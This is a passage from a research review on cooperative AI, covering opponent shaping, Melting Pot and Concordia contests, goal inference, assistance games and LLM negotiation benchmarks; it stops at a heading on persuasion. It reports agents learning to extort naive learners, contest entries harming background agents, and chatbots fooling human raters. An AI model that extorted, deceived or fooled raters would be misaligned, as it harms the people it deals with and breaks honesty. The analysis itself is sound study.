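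Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats the other player as part of the environment. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q̂(*a*) of each action *a*. It then chooses *a* with a probability proportional to *p*(*a*) × exp(βQ̂(*a*)), where *p*(*a*) is the network's predicted probability that the agent will take action *a* and β is a small constant. Cicero's planner combined a forecast with expected gains in much the same way. In each of 30 phases, Weis and colleagues collected 20,000 new games and retrained the network on all the games so far, so that small improvements accumulated.

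With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then analysed how this happened.

They first trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to identify an unfamiliar strategy during a game and switch to the best response without changing its network weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models adapt to the text of a conversation in a similar way.

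The researchers then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because an opponent that always looks for the best response can be led into cooperating on unfair terms. An extortioner trained with the predictive method earned about 0.9 points per round, more than its victim but slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. One trained with A2C earned about 1.25 against its own frozen opponent.

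Finally, two of these extortioners played each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more during a game, and further training reinforced this until they normally cooperated. With A2C, the agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

### What the ablations show about inference

Weis and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with part of the set-up removed. In the first, they kept the mixture of co-players but told each agent whom it was facing, by giving it either the five numbers that define a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. In the second, they removed the random fixed strategies, so the agents trained only against another learner. The agents ended in mutual defection both times.

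The first outcome is awkward for the idea that understanding leads to cooperation, because the agents knew more about their co-players than before and cooperated less. A plausible explanation is that the label let them learn separate habits for each kind of co-player. They no longer had to observe a fellow learner and adapt to it, so that learner had no adaptive behaviour to shape. The need to infer who the co-player was mattered because it made the agents responsive and therefore open to pressure. The varied pool alone cannot explain the cooperation, since the agents given the label had the same pool.

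Inference thus led to cooperation indirectly in this experiment. The agents learned to adapt to any partner, rather than identifying a trustworthy one and deciding to work with it. Adapting made them vulnerable, and when both sides were vulnerable, neither could profit from defection for long.

The evidence comes from one game with two players and two actions. The random strategies react only to the previous round. Weis and colleagues did not report games with people or with agents built in other ways. The fixed length of 100 rounds also allows backward induction. The researchers relied on their small networks treating the game as endless, but a more capable agent that counts rounds might not do so.

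### Predicting the other side or caring about it

In another study from February 2026, revised in August, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues reach a different view of what produces cooperation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates an agent's ability to predict its partner from the weight it gives to the partner's payoff. The agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which perception and action both minimise a quantity called free energy. In these experiments, that mostly means maximising (1 − λ) times the agent's own expected payoff plus λ times the partner's, so an agent with λ = 0 is purely selfish.

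Some agents used a fixed rule to predict their partner's behaviour from past moves. Others also used those moves to estimate four hidden traits: how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts, and how much weight it gives to the agent's payoff. The table shows the percentage of rounds, out of 100, in which both players cooperated.

| λ of the two players | Fixed prediction rule | With inference of the partner's traits |
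|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 28.5 | 53.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 82.9 | 82.9 |

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that inference facilitates cooperation modestly and cannot replace concern for the other player. This fits the results for pairs with a caring partner, where inference added at most about six points. But the effect was more than modest between equally caring players, where inference added 18 points at λ = 0.3 and nearly 25 at λ = 0.4. Some of that gain may not come from better prediction, because only the agents with inference received a bonus for moves likely to reveal something about the partner.

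The result for selfish agents is less informative than it looks, because most of the experiments used agents that consider only the current round. Each agent got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating lowers its own expected score by 1 + *q* and raises its partner's by 4 − *q*. Cooperation is the better choice only if λ(4 − *q*) > (1 − λ)(1 + *q*), which simplifies to 5λ > 1 + *q*. At λ = 0 this is false for every value of *q*, so no forecast of the partner's move could have made a selfish agent that considers only the current round prefer cooperation.

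But planning further ahead can increase cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues had an agent with λ = 0.3 play against a tit-for-tat partner. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in 95% when it also considered the next one. Looking ahead allowed its prediction that the partner would reciprocate to influence its decision. With partners that hardly responded to the agent's moves, longer planning made little difference or slightly reduced cooperation.

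The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Weis and colleagues' agents gave no weight to the other player's payoff and still learned to cooperate, but they optimised results over a whole game against co-players that responded to them. Understanding a partner does not help an agent that gives no weight to the partner's payoff and considers only the current round. Concern for the other side can also leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and earned 4.99 points per round less than that partner. It could recognise the exploitation, but it could not stop cooperating because its λ was fixed.

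### An agent that cares and retaliates

An October 2026 method combines concern for the other side with the ability to withdraw it. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start from the Q-function, an agent's estimate of the long-term value of each combination of moves. The agent has no access to the other player's rewards, so it swaps the roles and asks what the situation would be worth if it were in the other's place. It values its action *a* as

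Q(*a*, *b*) + αQ(*b̂*, *a*)

Here *b* is the opponent's action, *b̂* is the response that a learned opponent model predicts, and α is the weight on the opponent's interests. Changing the plus to a minus gives a hostile policy, which the agent learns alongside the friendly one.

The friendly policy alone was easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues paired it with a learner trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation. The friendly agent earned 0.7 per round and the PPO learner 3.7. The researchers then let the agent switch between the friendly and hostile policies. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse it does against the opponent's moves than it would have done against a cooperative player's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds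 and then returns to cooperation.

With the switch, the two players together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. This worked whether the agent had been trained in advance or was still learning. The results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, where players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and can freeze each other with a beam. The joint score averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely friendly one, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent also fired the beam far more often, a form of punishment that helps against an exploiter but does little when two players mainly need to divide up the work.

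Opponent modelling plays a smaller part in the switch than the method's description suggests. In the published formula, the predicted response appears in both values the agent compares and cancels out, so the decision to punish depends on what the opponent actually did. Swapping roles also assumes that the other player has the same actions and ranks the outcomes in the same order. The method still worked when payoffs differed in size, but an agent that evaluates others using its own Q-function cannot discover that their preferences differ from its own. So far, the method handles only two players.

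Researchers have also begun to apply shaping to language models, and Weis and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, uses a method that observes a co-player over several updates, as M-FOS and COALA-PG do. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche and colleagues, models the co-player's update explicitly, like LOLA and advantage alignment. Weis and colleagues expect their own method to suit large models, because these already learn in context and train on varied behaviour, but they tested it only on small networks.

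### Scores on the five tests

| Test | LOLA and its successors | Weis and colleagues' in-context inference | Reciprocal Q-augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Not shown: LOLA assumes the opponent's next step, and estimating its parameters weakened cooperation | Indirect evidence: agents found good responses to unlabelled strategies | Not shown: the evidence consists of rewards |
| New partners | Partial: success with several learning algorithms, mostly after training against each | Partial: new strategies, but all of the five-number type | Pass in simple games: an agent trained only with itself brought a PPO learner to cooperate |
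| Use | Pass: the expected effect on the other's learning changes the agent's strategy | Pass: agents adapt during a game | Partial: predictions shape both policies but not the switch between them |
| Joint gain | Partial: equals often cooperate, but naive learners can end up worse off than under mutual defection | Pass between learning agents in one game | Pass in the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertain in CleanUp-Lite |
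| Soundness | Partial: later teams confirmed that LOLA pairs cooperate, and found settings where they fail | Partial: informative ablations, but A2C was unstable in one step | Partial: few runs and only two players |

These are the first passes on joint gain in games where the players' interests conflict, but the agents reached it through exploitation. The 2020 agenda expressed the hope that gains in coercive skill would cancel out when both sides improve. These experiments support that hope for equally capable agents, whose attempts at extortion turned into cooperation. But when only one side has the skill, the same training teaches agents to extort the naive learner. A person who adjusts to an AI system's behaviour without trying to influence it in return would be in much the same position as that learner.

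## Melting Pot and Concordia: mixed-motive tests with unfamiliar agents

Most of the shaping experiments involved two players with two actions each, and many of the agents had trained together. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, places trained agents with unfamiliar ones in games of up to 16 players, whose interests usually conflict in part. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had also co-written the 2020 agenda, which appeared seven months earlier.

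### Scoring agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues call the physical part of a game, including its map, objects and rules, the "substrate". Designers may train their agents in it for as long as they like. For the test, the evaluators add a "background population" of agents that the designers' agents have never met. A substrate and a background population together make a "scenario". The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

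Developers train the background agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for particular behaviours, and combine these behaviours with simple code. Fictitious co-play similarly builds a varied set of partners, but the background agents are used only for testing.

The agents under test are the "focal" agents. If *m* of the players are focal, the score is

R̄ = (1/*m*) × Σ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the expected total reward of player *i* and the sum runs over the focal players only. If five focal agents collect 100 apples each and two background agents collect 10 each, the score is 100. It would still be 100 if the background agents had collected nothing. Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure partly because the total for all players is always zero in purely competitive games. They suggest also recording the background agents' rewards, which would reveal harm to others.

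The game Clean Up has seven players and the same apples and river as CleanUp-Lite. Cleaning takes time and earns nothing, so each player prefers to pick apples while somebody else cleans. If nobody cleans, the apples soon run out.

The scenarios vary which agents a focal agent plays with. It may visit altruists who clean whatever others do, a group that takes turns, or reciprocators who clean only if others do. In other scenarios, the focal agents are in the majority and a free rider joins them. An agent has to start cleaning to get reciprocators to help, but it can do well among altruists without ever cleaning. It therefore benefits from telling these groups apart, but the scoring also rewards it for taking advantage of the altruists.

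Leibo and colleagues trained several kinds of learner for a billion steps each, some on their own reward and some on the group's. In Clean Up, only the agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play. In a version of the Stag Hunt, some of these prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but much worse with unfamiliar agents. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. Selfish agents failed in Clean Up even when they were trained directly in the test scenarios with the same background agents, so training with their test partners did not make them cooperate.

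The 2020 agenda called for environments in which cooperative skill is necessary, learnable and measurable. Melting Pot measures something clearly defined, and most of its games are learnable, although none of the 2021 agents beat random play in the cooking games, even with their training partners. It was less clear whether agents needed cooperative skill to score well, and a 2023 contest gave outsiders a reason to find out.

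### A contest won by hand-written rules

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the Melting Pot Contest, so the agenda's successors can claim more credit for it than for most of the earlier work. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted over 600 participants, who prepared agents for four games: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a competition over territory, and a harvest in which players disagree about which colour of berry to plant. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then ranked 23 teams by their average score on 51 hidden scenarios, scaled so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline. Eight teams scored above 1.

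The winning entry followed a separate set of rules that its designers wrote for each game, with no learning. The organisers describe these rules in their *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along the western wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line only pick apples. A cleaner stops when, over 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). The cleaners thus get reciprocators to start cleaning and then leave the work to them. In the territory game, the agents fire a beam to identify themselves to each other and attack any player who does not respond.

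These rules take the behaviour of others into account, so the entry arguably meets the agenda's broad definition of understanding. But the designers, rather than the agents, had worked out how the other players would behave, and they could refine the rules by watching those players. The recognition signals are private conventions, like the codes of self-play agents in Hanabi, and they helped a team favour its own side.

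Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They found that high-scoring entries often left the background agents with little, especially those that used hard-coded rules. In one video, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked entries game by game, varied the hidden scenarios more and used several measures of social welfare. In 2021, the suite's creators had suggested measuring the background agents' rewards, but the contest did not use this for its ranking.

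*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the contest's organisers, examines where the entries earned their points. It uses labels for the social skills each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following conventions, and keeps seven of these skills. Its statistical model gives each entry an ability θ for each skill and a base rate ρ. The expected score is the product of seven factors, one per skill: θ if the scenario requires the skill and ρ if it doesn't. With ρ = 0.95, the expected score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario that requires none of the skills. It falls to 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or 0.44, if the scenario requires one skill for which the entry has θ = 0.6.

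The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the higher-scoring entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial abilities.

This supports the organisers' own doubts, but the labels are rough. Of 13 distinct labels, the researchers kept only the seven that were associated with lower scores. Entries did no worse where they supposedly needed the other six skills. The model also doesn't account for which game is being played, so a team that excelled in one game with few labelled demands would get a high base rate for that reason alone.

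*Stateful active facilitator* (2022) criticises Melting Pot for having no quantitative notion of coordination, which makes it hard to vary the difficulty in a controlled way. A good result on "Melting Pot" also doesn't always involve unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents only in the original games.

### Concordia and the language-model agents

The successor contest, held for the NeurIPS conference in 2024, moved from grid worlds to text. In Concordia, an agent describes its intended action in ordinary language, and a language model acting as "game master" determines what happens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, the main goal was to build a community of researchers, and the secondary goal was to find out which agent designs lead to more cooperation.

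Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The five settings were haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub with friends, negotiating an alliance between two villages, a reality show built from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a labour dispute. In the labour dispute, a strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but anyone who keeps working earns wages in the meantime. Agents met new variations of these settings and unfamiliar partners, some of whom offered no opportunity for cooperation.

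All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote only the code around it, which managed the agent's memory, prompts and calculations, so the ranking compares agent designs rather than models. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the theoretical minimum for each scenario and 1 the maximum, and the average was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

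Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest measures cooperation. But these scenarios may simply have been harder for a small model. The researchers found that agents often lost sight of their task, and they attribute this largely to the language model.

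After the first round, the five leading entries and the baseline played each other. The table gives their Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess.

| Agent | First round | Among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

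After the change of partners, the first-round leader fell to last place, behind even the baseline. Its first-round lead had been small, however. It was 26 points ahead of fifth place, which by the usual Elo formula means it would win only about 54% of comparisons with the fifth-placed agent. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth among the finalists and the baseline last. But all the methods agreed on the top three, led by taehun_cgcal, so the change of partners did alter the order.

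Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues therefore warn that the low scores may reflect overfitting (tuning an agent too closely to the practice scenarios) rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. The results also come from a single small model released in 2024, so they don't show how the far stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

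### Hypothetical Minds

Contest scores do not measure whether an agent has worked out what the others are doing. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Melting Pot agent that writes out what it thinks the others are doing in readable sentences. The agent uses the language model GPT-4 and receives its view of the game as text.

After an encounter, GPT-4 reads the agent's record of past events and writes a hypothesis about the other player, for example that it always plays rock. It then predicts the player's next choice separately from the new hypothesis and from up to five of the best earlier ones. Once the player has acted, each hypothesis gets a reward *r* of 1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one, and the agent updates the hypothesis's value V:

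V ← V + 0.3(*r* − V)

If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. The agent treats a hypothesis as confirmed at 0.7, so it needs all four. Four random guesses among three options would all be correct about once in 81 attempts. A single mistake lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23, which lets the agent drop the hypothesis quickly if the other player changes strategy.

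GPT-4 bases its plan on the confirmed hypothesis with the highest value, or on the newest hypothesis if none is confirmed. When it writes new hypotheses, it is also given the best earlier ones so it can refine them. It breaks the plan into smaller goals, and an ordinary pathfinding program moves the agent. In games with many players, the agent keeps separate hypotheses about each of them. The design combines literal theory of mind (correctly predicting what another agent will do) with functional theory of mind (acting well on that prediction).

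Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios, with five episodes each. They compared it with three other agents based on language models and two trained by reinforcement learning, one of which, OPRE, was designed for games with several players.

| Game | Scenarios | Result for Hypothetical Minds |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors with two players | 9 | Best in all nine |
| Rock, paper, scissors with eight players | 8 | Best in six |
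| Cooking in a divided kitchen | 3 | Best in all three |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | Best in five, but OPRE was best overall |

The researchers then removed parts of the agent in the two-player version of rock, paper, scissors. Without hypothesis testing and refinement, GPT-4 still wrote a hypothesis each time, but the agent acted on it without checking it and received less reward. With testing, average returns exceeded 10 in all nine scenarios, and refinement helped particularly against an opponent that always counters the agent's previous move. GPT-4 could find the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not consistently. The agent's reward was near zero or negative while it gathered information and consistently high once it had confirmed a hypothesis.

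### When a fixed policy does as well

Cross and colleagues point out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed policies such as always defecting or playing tit-for-tat can earn high rewards without identifying the partner's strategy. They also suggest that OPRE may have won because it collected the game's resources more efficiently, since GPT-4 often sent their agent on unnecessarily long walks. Total reward depends on both social reasoning and navigation skill, so a high or low score is weak evidence about either.

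Rock, paper, scissors is a better test of whether an agent responds to its opponent. If each win or loss counts for one point, a policy that always plays rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* averages *p* − *s* against a player who always chooses rock, *s* − *r* against one who always chooses paper and *r* − *p* against one who always chooses scissors. These scores add up to zero, so no such policy can average a positive score against all three. A policy that plays whatever beats the opponent's last move would beat these three, but it would average zero over time against a fourth opponent, which counters the agent's own last move. Hypothetical Minds earned positive returns against all four.

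Seventeen of the 30 scenarios are purely competitive. The game in which the researchers removed the hypothesis testing is too, so the best evidence of understanding comes from a game in which joint gain is impossible. In the ten mixed-motive scenarios, the agent did best of all with tit-for-tat partners because it cooperated steadily and forgave occasional defections. With some partners that defected at first, it defected in return until they switched to conditional cooperation, and then cooperated, which resembles opponent shaping. However, GPT-4's training data presumably includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and without the same ablation in that game, it is unclear how much hypothesis testing contributed.

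### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Melting Pot contest entries | Concordia contest entries | Hypothetical Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Not tested: the ranking used rewards only | Not tested | Partial: confirmed hypotheses predicted well, but there is no comparison of accuracy with other agents |
| New partners | Partial: eight of 23 teams beat the best baseline, but the leaders did badly in some games | Weak: only five entries clearly beat the baseline | Pass: it inferred strategies during play without training |
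| Use | Partial: the winner's agents responded to others by rules written in advance | Not isolated | Pass: performance fell without hypothesis testing |
| Joint gain | Fail for many leading entries, whose background partners often did poorly | Partial: moderate success in some negotiations | Partial: cooperation with reciprocating partners, with only its own reward reported |
| Soundness | Weak: the organisers found that entries could win without cooperating | Partial: signs of overfitting and a single small model | Partial: five episodes per scenario, and the main ablation in a competitive game |

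## Inferring what another party wants: assistance, negotiation and persuasion

Hypothetical Minds infers which strategy another player is following. Strategies change with the situation, so the goals in the 2020 agenda also include understanding the preferences behind them. How hard preferences are to infer depends largely on whether the other party wants to be understood. A user normally wants an assistant to know their goal, but a negotiator may lose money if the other side learns how badly they want a deal.

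### From an action to a goal

The standard method is planning in reverse. An observer who can work out how a person with a given goal would act can use Bayes' rule to treat an action as evidence about the goal:

P(*g* | *a*, *s*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a* | *g*, *s*)

Here *g* is a possible goal, *a* the action and *s* the situation. P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The last term is the probability that a roughly rational person with that goal would act this way, usually written as

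P(*a* | *g*, *s*) = exp(βQ(*a*)) / Σ exp(βQ(*a*′))

Q(*a*) is the value of action *a* to a person with goal *g*, and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random.

Suppose a shopper stands between an apple stall on the left and an orange stall on the right, several steps from each. One shopper in five wants apples. A shopper loses 1 point for every step and has to retrace any step in the wrong direction, so a step towards the preferred fruit is worth 2 points more than a step away from it. With β = 1, an apple lover goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and an orange lover with probability 0.12. When a shopper steps left, the probability that they want apples rises from 0.20 to 0.65, and a second step left raises it to 0.93. With β = 0.1, shoppers wander almost at random, and the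 first step raises the probability only to 0.23.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) traces this model of action to work from 2007 and 2009, and points out that it covers only small slips in carrying out a plan. People also make bad plans, so *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Its program could infer a goal even from a failed attempt, which an assistant needs to do to help somebody who is stuck.

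### When the observed party gains by misleading

Now suppose the fruit seller is watching and will raise the price of whichever fruit the shopper seems to want. An apple lover who starts to the right loses 2 points on the detour but may save more than that on the price. After one step to the right, the seller, still using the formula, lowers the probability that the shopper wants apples from 0.20 to 0.03. Further steps to the right make the seller more confident in this wrong conclusion.

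A lower β would make the seller less confident but would not correct the mistake. The shopper is acting quite rationally, and the seller's Q is wrong because it leaves out what the shopper gains from being misread. A warier seller can include that gain, but shoppers can respond in turn. If both kinds of shopper step right equally often, the step is no evidence of either kind, and the probability stays at 0.20.

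The deceptive buyers and sceptical sellers in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* behaved similarly. But in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious simulated agents mistook a sincere partner for a deceptive one and did worse as a result.

### Assistance games

An assistance game removes the motive to mislead. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

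J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)]

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *h*ₜ and *m*ₜ are the human's and the machine's actions, and γ discounts later rewards. θ stands for the goal, which the machine has to infer from what the human does.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. A chatbot trained on ratings can earn a high one by fooling the rater, and it has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game the reward depends on the user's real goal, so asking a clarifying question can raise the reward. Earlier researchers had solved such games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals.

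The test is a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Both players gain 1 point when placing or breaking a block brings the grid closer to the plan, and lose 1 point when it moves the grid further from the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

PPO, the standard learning algorithm used as a baseline in the previous sections, learned to do almost nothing here because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. Its network uses the history so far to estimate which action to take, how well the game is going, which block belongs in each position, and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and go, uses these estimates to simulate the results of different actions. After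 each batch of games, training compares the predicted blocks with the actual plan and the predicted human moves with the actual ones.

With a simulated human, the best PPO variant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The simulated human needed 158 building actions with AssistanceZero's help, compared with 200 when working alone. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the trained network had learned what the search contributed.

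The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of human play. Models that only maximised reward built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. piKL, the method behind Cicero's planning, was the best compromise and finished 75%.

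In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

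Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full training from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The human study is still good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from a stranger's actions and act on it. But this is the vertical case, which the agenda largely left to AI alignment, and nobody in the game could gain by hiding the plan.

### Reading a negotiator's priorities

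In horizontal cases, each side has its own preferences and some reason to conceal them. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng et al., 2024) tests whether language models can follow such preferences through a conversation. It uses 395 dialogues in which two people play campsite neighbours dividing packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, the model has to rank the items by importance to each person, state what each person thinks the other's ranking is, and name the intention behind each message.

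| | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a person's priorities correctly | 63.3 | 91.1 |
| Knows what one person thinks the other wants | 58.2 | 91.1 |
| Gets the priorities right in every round of a conversation | 17.7 | 75.4 |
| Gets priorities, beliefs and intentions all right | 3.7 | 43.8 |

GPT-4 achieved the first three model scores and Claude 2.1 the last. Both models date from 2023, so the gap may have closed since then. The scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 ranked priorities correctly 63% of the time when it answered separate questions about the high, medium and low priority in a single prompt, but only 20% when it had to give one ranking.

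A more basic limitation is that NegotiationToM takes its correct answers from annotators, who recorded what the conversation seemed to reveal, rather than from the ranking each participant received before the talks. If someone successfully concealed a need for firewood, a model that was deceived would still get full marks. The benchmark therefore tests comprehension of what negotiators convey more than detection of what they hide. Chan and colleagues also note that the model only observes and never has to negotiate.

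### Whether better inference raises joint value

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models, as buyer and seller, negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and sometimes gave an agent a ranked summary of the other side's. In the table, 0 is the point at which a party would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations with Qwen3-235B.

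| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When both sides knew each other's priorities, joint value rose by about 5%, but the buyer got all of the increase and the seller ended slightly worse off. The seller did worst when only the seller knew the other side's priorities.

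Even the small joint gain is uncertain, because the averages appear to cover only completed deals. The reported standard errors are too small for the failures to be included. Counting each failure as zero for both sides gives totals of 0.95 when neither side knew, 0.97 when only the buyer knew, 0.87 when only the seller knew and 0.99 when both knew. On this count, informing only the seller reduced joint value because more negotiations failed.

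By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written in their reasoning about the seller's main priorities was correct, so ignorance was not the problem. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return, and the final price depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. Deals came no closer to the efficient ones, and the share of failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

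By the Cooperative AI agenda's standard, the more serious failure is that two agents who knew what the other valued so rarely traded things that mattered little to one of them and a lot to the other. Cosentino and colleagues see the main failure as the informed side's inability to use its knowledge to its own advantage, but the agenda does not fault a seller for failing to exploit a buyer.

A more structured method produced a larger gain. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, used a negotiation among six parties about a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all of them. Each agent keeps a list of hypotheses about another party's priorities and updates the probability of each hypothesis *k* after every round:

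P(*k* | *d*, *z*) ∝ P(*d* | *k*) × P(*z* | *k*) × P(*k*)

Here *d* is the deal the party proposed and *z* is a preference that GPT-4.1 extracted from the party's message. The probability that a party stresses an issue equals the issue's share of the party's total concern. If one hypothesis gives an issue a weight of 50% and another gives it 20%, a message stressing that issue is 2.5 times as likely under the first.

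| How agents estimated the others' preferences | All six agree, only the leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates |
|---|---|---|
| From offers and messages, with Bayes' rule | 46% | 62% |
| From offers alone, with Bayes' rule | 45% | 56% |
| The language model guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% |

Without explicit estimates, all six parties agreed in 37% of the 500 runs. A unanimous deal leaves every party better off than no deal, so more frequent agreement is a joint gain, although Konishi and colleagues do not report the total value of the deals. Accuracy alone does not explain the gain, because the language model's direct guesses were on average nearly as accurate as the full method's (a mean squared error of 163, compared with 159) yet made agreement less likely when everyone relied on them. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because its errors were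 more evenly spread across the parties.

The method also assumes that messages are mostly truthful. A party that pretended to care about an issue in order to trade it away later would push the estimates in the wrong direction, as the apple lover did with the seller. Konishi and colleagues propose weighting each party's messages by how well they match its offers, but have not tested this.

Stronger models seem to create more joint value even without such additions. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer with private information about demand. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Who got the larger share depended more on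 which company made the models. Liang and Xu did not measure what the agents believed about each other, so the extra value could come from better arithmetic as well as better inference.

### Persuading a target whose mind is hidden

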